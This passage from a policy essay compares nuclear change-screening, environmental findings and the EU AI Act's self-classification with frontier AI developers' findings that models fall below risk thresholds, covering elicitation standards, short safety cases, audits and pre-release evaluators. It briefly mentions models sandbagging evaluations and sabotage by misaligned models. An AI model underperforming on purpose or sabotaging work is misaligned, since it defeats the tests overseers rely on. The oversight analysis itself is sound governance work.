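It is unclear whether a full NRC review would have caught the error. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office believed that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the agency would not have approved it, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). Other officials supported the original decision or couldn't say whether the operator had needed approval.

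Inspectors had looked at the paperwork in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine sample, and accepted it. NRC experts who read it after the shutdown found that some conclusions had too little support and that the operator had not listed some changes of method. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right. The main inspector said he might have probed further if he had had the experience he gained later. Sampling therefore works only if reviewers have the time and skill to find a mistake.

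The written summaries did little to help. The inspector general looked at how NRC staff had handled 21 recent updates to plants' safety reports. Staff were supposed to review each update within 90 days and consider the changes made under section 50.59 as part of the review. They met the deadline for five updates and took more than a year over nine, and only two of the reviews mentioned the section 50.59 changes. In 2016, the NRC decided that inspections would be enough and that its headquarters staff would stop reviewing the summaries.

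The NRC may soon loosen the rule. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change their evaluation methods without approval if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models and simulations.

### Environmental screening

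American federal agencies make a similar decision about the environment. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to make revisions to NEPA use in recent executive order rulemaking* (2026), a 1970 law requires them to evaluate the environmental effects of their proposed actions. An agency often starts with a short assessment. If this shows no significant effect, the agency explains why in a "finding of no significant impact" and does not have to write a much longer environmental impact statement. (The NRC made such a finding about its own 1999 revision of section 50.59.) Opponents can challenge these findings in court, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to give agencies substantial deference.

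The EU has a stricter rule on reasons. For many types of construction project, a national authority decides case by case whether the builder must carry out a full environmental assessment. Since a 2014 amendment to the EU directive, an authority that decides against an assessment has had to publish its main reasons, with reference to listed criteria such as the project's size and the site's sensitivity. If the decision depends on measures the builder has proposed to prevent damage, the authority must list those too. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that affected neighbours must be able to contest a decision that no assessment was necessary.

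Builders can try to avoid an assessment by splitting a large project into parts that each look too small to need one, so European authorities have to consider the combined effect. Clearing each new AI model by comparison with the last one carries a similar risk, because each change can look too small to need a safety case even if the combined change is large.

In both systems, a public authority makes the finding, even if the company supplies most of the facts. AI developers make their own.

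### Self-classification under the EU's AI Act

The closest legal parallel is in the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control, which aren't specific to frontier models. The Act normally treats these systems as high-risk, but a provider can decide that its system is an exception, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under *Article 6* (European Commission), the provider must document this assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

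If an authority has "sufficient reason" to think a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, it must evaluate the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 80*. A provider that misclassified the system to escape the rules can be fined. Authorities can also use the database to choose which systems to check.

The European Commission proposed to abolish the duty to register these systems in the database, but the European Parliament and the member states restored it in a simpler form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it also removed from the entry the list of countries where the system was available and the short summary of the grounds for considering it not high-risk.

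The provider must still state which exception it relies on, so the public will learn that a company has claimed an exception but not why it thinks the exception applies. Leaving out the summary can't save much work, because the provider must write the full assessment anyway. The summary would probably have been the most useful part of the entry for anyone trying to find doubtful classifications.

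Nobody yet knows how well these checks work, because they don't apply until 2 December 2027. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that they were still in draft in July.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

These regimes share several devices, and most could apply to below-threshold findings in some form.

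| Device | Example | Use for a below-threshold finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasons | All the regimes above | Would carry over directly |
| Fixed criteria | The eight nuclear criteria | Only partly, because no regulator has approved a baseline |
| Register | The AI Act's database | Would carry over, if somebody read the entries |
| Right of challenge | Court cases over environmental findings | Limited, because much of the evidence is secret |
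| Sampling by inspectors | NRC inspections | Would carry over, but there are few models and few qualified inspectors |
| Penalties | Fines for deliberate misclassification | Suitable for concealment and skipped tests, less so for honest mistakes |

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI decisions is the baseline for comparison. "More than a minimal increase" has a meaning at a nuclear plant because the operator compares the change with an analysis that the NRC has reviewed. Even so, the NRC's inspector general found that the official guidance didn't clearly define the phrase, and one inspector with more than ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to understand it. An AI developer can only compare a new model with an older one, and outsiders may never have reviewed its judgement about the older one. The models that have been through the full process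 in the EU's Code of Practice come closest to a baseline, but the AI Office receives the developer's report without having to approve it.

A new model is also a bigger change than a new steam generator, which leaves most of the plant as it was. Further training can alter many of a model's abilities at once, including some the developer wasn't trying to change.

The last nuclear criterion would be the most useful for AI. An operator generally needs approval to change the method behind its safety analysis, so it can't simply switch to one that gives a more favourable answer. It doesn't need approval if the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose.

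AI developers often change their methods. In 2026, Anthropic changed its tests for automated research and the wording of its novel-weapons threshold. Under an equivalent of the nuclear rule, it would have had to show that each new version was at least as strict as the old one, or get an outsider's approval. Waiting for approval could delay necessary improvements, because tests quickly stop being useful, but a rule could let developers add tests or make them stricter without approval.

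If a regulator punished every mistaken finding, developers would have a reason to stop looking once they had a reassuring result. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, recommends penalties for false or misleading statements and for failing to carry out required evaluations. Developers can avoid both, but they can't guarantee that their findings will be correct.

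### Minimum standards for elicitation

A regulator or standards body could specify how hard a developer must try to bring out an ability before reporting that a model lacks it. The EU's Code already includes a general requirement to use state-of-the-art methods. A more specific standard might require a version of the model that rarely refuses, several attempts at each task, some training on correct answers to expose sandbagging, and a token budget as large as a realistic attacker could afford.

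Automated tests would cost little. AISI's hacking tests cost roughly $10 an attempt, and at that price ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Laboratory studies with people cost far more, so a standard could reasonably reserve them for models close to a threshold.

The more serious objection is that a fixed number would soon be out of date. A token budget set in the summer of 2025 would probably have been too low for the models released that winter. Companies might also treat the minimum as all that anyone could expect of them.

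A standard could require the developer to keep raising the budget until the score levels off, instead of setting fixed numbers. If the score is still rising at the largest practical budget, as it was in AISI's hacking tests, the developer would have to publish the scores and explain why further gains would not take the model across the threshold.

### A short safety case for every frontier model

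A developer could write a safety case for every frontier model, including those it considers too weak to be dangerous. For a weak model, this might take only a few pages. The developer would quote the threshold, give the evidence for each premise of the finding, and state which result would have changed the conclusion. It would also state what protection would remain if the finding were wrong, and when the finding should expire.

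Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows for something like this. It recommends that developers argue for the safety of their systems with respect to sabotage by misaligned models, and says the argument may at first be "relatively simple" and rest mainly on the models' limited abilities. It also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for each release.

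Critics could say that such a rule would produce paperwork without improving safety. The operator of San Onofre had a written evaluation, and the error was not in it. Staff could also end up writing each short case by copying the last one.

The burden would be light by nuclear standards. Even a developer that released a new model every fortnight would write 26 short cases a year, compared with about 475 screenings for one reactor. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC also lets operators match the detail of an evaluation to the importance and complexity of the change, and the same approach would suit AI models.

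Writing a safety case would not make the reasoning good, but it would give outsiders an argument to examine. They had one for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

### Audits and levels of assurance

A written case is still the company's own account. In a January 2026 paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts check companies' safety claims using non-public information. Their four proposed AI Assurance Levels would indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions.

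Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risk across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

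A level 1 auditor of a below-threshold finding could judge whether the reported scores supported the conclusion but might have to largely trust the company's elicitation. With level 2 access, the auditor could read transcripts of failed attempts, interview employees who disagreed and look for results the company had left out. METR's November review of Anthropic had some of these features, including staff interviews and access to internal data.

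Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings expire, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A below-threshold finding might lapse, for example, if the developer trained the model further or a new scaffold raised the model's scores on similar tasks.

The main obstacle is a shortage of experts who can audit these findings. Brundage and colleagues say that increasing the number of auditors quickly, without lowering quality, is among the most urgent challenges. They propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. Until there are enough auditors, most findings on frontier models will not get a thorough audit. Auditors could select some findings at random, so that every finding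 has at least a chance of review.

Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. A developer that can choose and pay its auditor may look for a lenient one, and the auditor may worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard terms of engagement and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry.

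Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from government or pooled industry funds. These are better safeguards than disclosure alone, because the developer would no longer choose or directly pay its reviewer. But random assignment needs enough good evaluators. If only two or three organisations could review a finding on automated research, developers would soon know all of them well.

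### Evaluators with access before release

Anthropic's framework would require large developers to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator and give it the full risk report, their most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would publish a review of the latest risk report. But developers would have to produce these reports only every six months, and the framework doesn't require a review before each release. A developer could therefore release a model based on a finding that no evaluator had yet examined.

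A stricter rule would require an outside opinion on the finding before release, and developers would object to the delay. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, enough time for a substantial set of biology tests. A review as thorough as METR's review of Anthropic's August finding could take nearly three months. Few companies would agree to hold back every model for that long, and users would have to wait longer for each new model's benefits.

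Evaluators could save time by starting while the company was still testing, as Apollo Research recommends. They could also check at first only whether the evidence was sufficient, and leave the full review until later. This might take a day or two for a model far below every threshold, but a few weeks' delay seems reasonable for one near a threshold that would require major new safeguards.

Access also creates a security risk because evaluators may need a version of the model without its safeguards, and attackers could try to steal it from them. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect such access in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. A small non-profit would struggle to defend itself against a state's hackers, so it may be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's own systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some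 members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

That arrangement gives the company more control over what evaluators see and which tools they can use. But security is not a good reason to refuse access altogether, because a few vetted evaluators would add little to the exposure Anthropic already had from its contractors.

### Letting third parties decide who must make the case

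Anthropic's policy goes further than any of these proposals. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and argue that their systems are safe, and then judge whether those arguments are good enough. It wants the third parties to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that independent bodies could do some of this voluntarily until governments act.

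With this change, a developer could still find that its model was below the threshold, but it would have to present that finding as part of a safety argument for others to judge, rather than as a reason not to make one.

Someone would then have to decide which developers to include. Anthropic's framework proposes including those that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anyone can apply such a rule without testing a model, but it could miss a small company that trains models unusually efficiently. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. But somebody would then again have to determine whether a model was above or below the threshold.

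The main objection to this kind of oversight is that a government could abuse it, for example by favouring one company or delaying releases for political reasons. Anthropic lists several possible protections, including one that would let a government agency act only on specified violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. These violations include missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, and a conclusion by the developer or the evaluator that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

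This protection would work badly against false negatives. If the developer and a qualified evaluator with enough time and access both missed a dangerous ability, the agency could not act, even if its own experts had found it. The AI Act's rule on wrongly classified systems suggests a compromise, in which an agency with good reason to doubt a finding could order a second evaluation by someone else but could not block the model on its own opinion.
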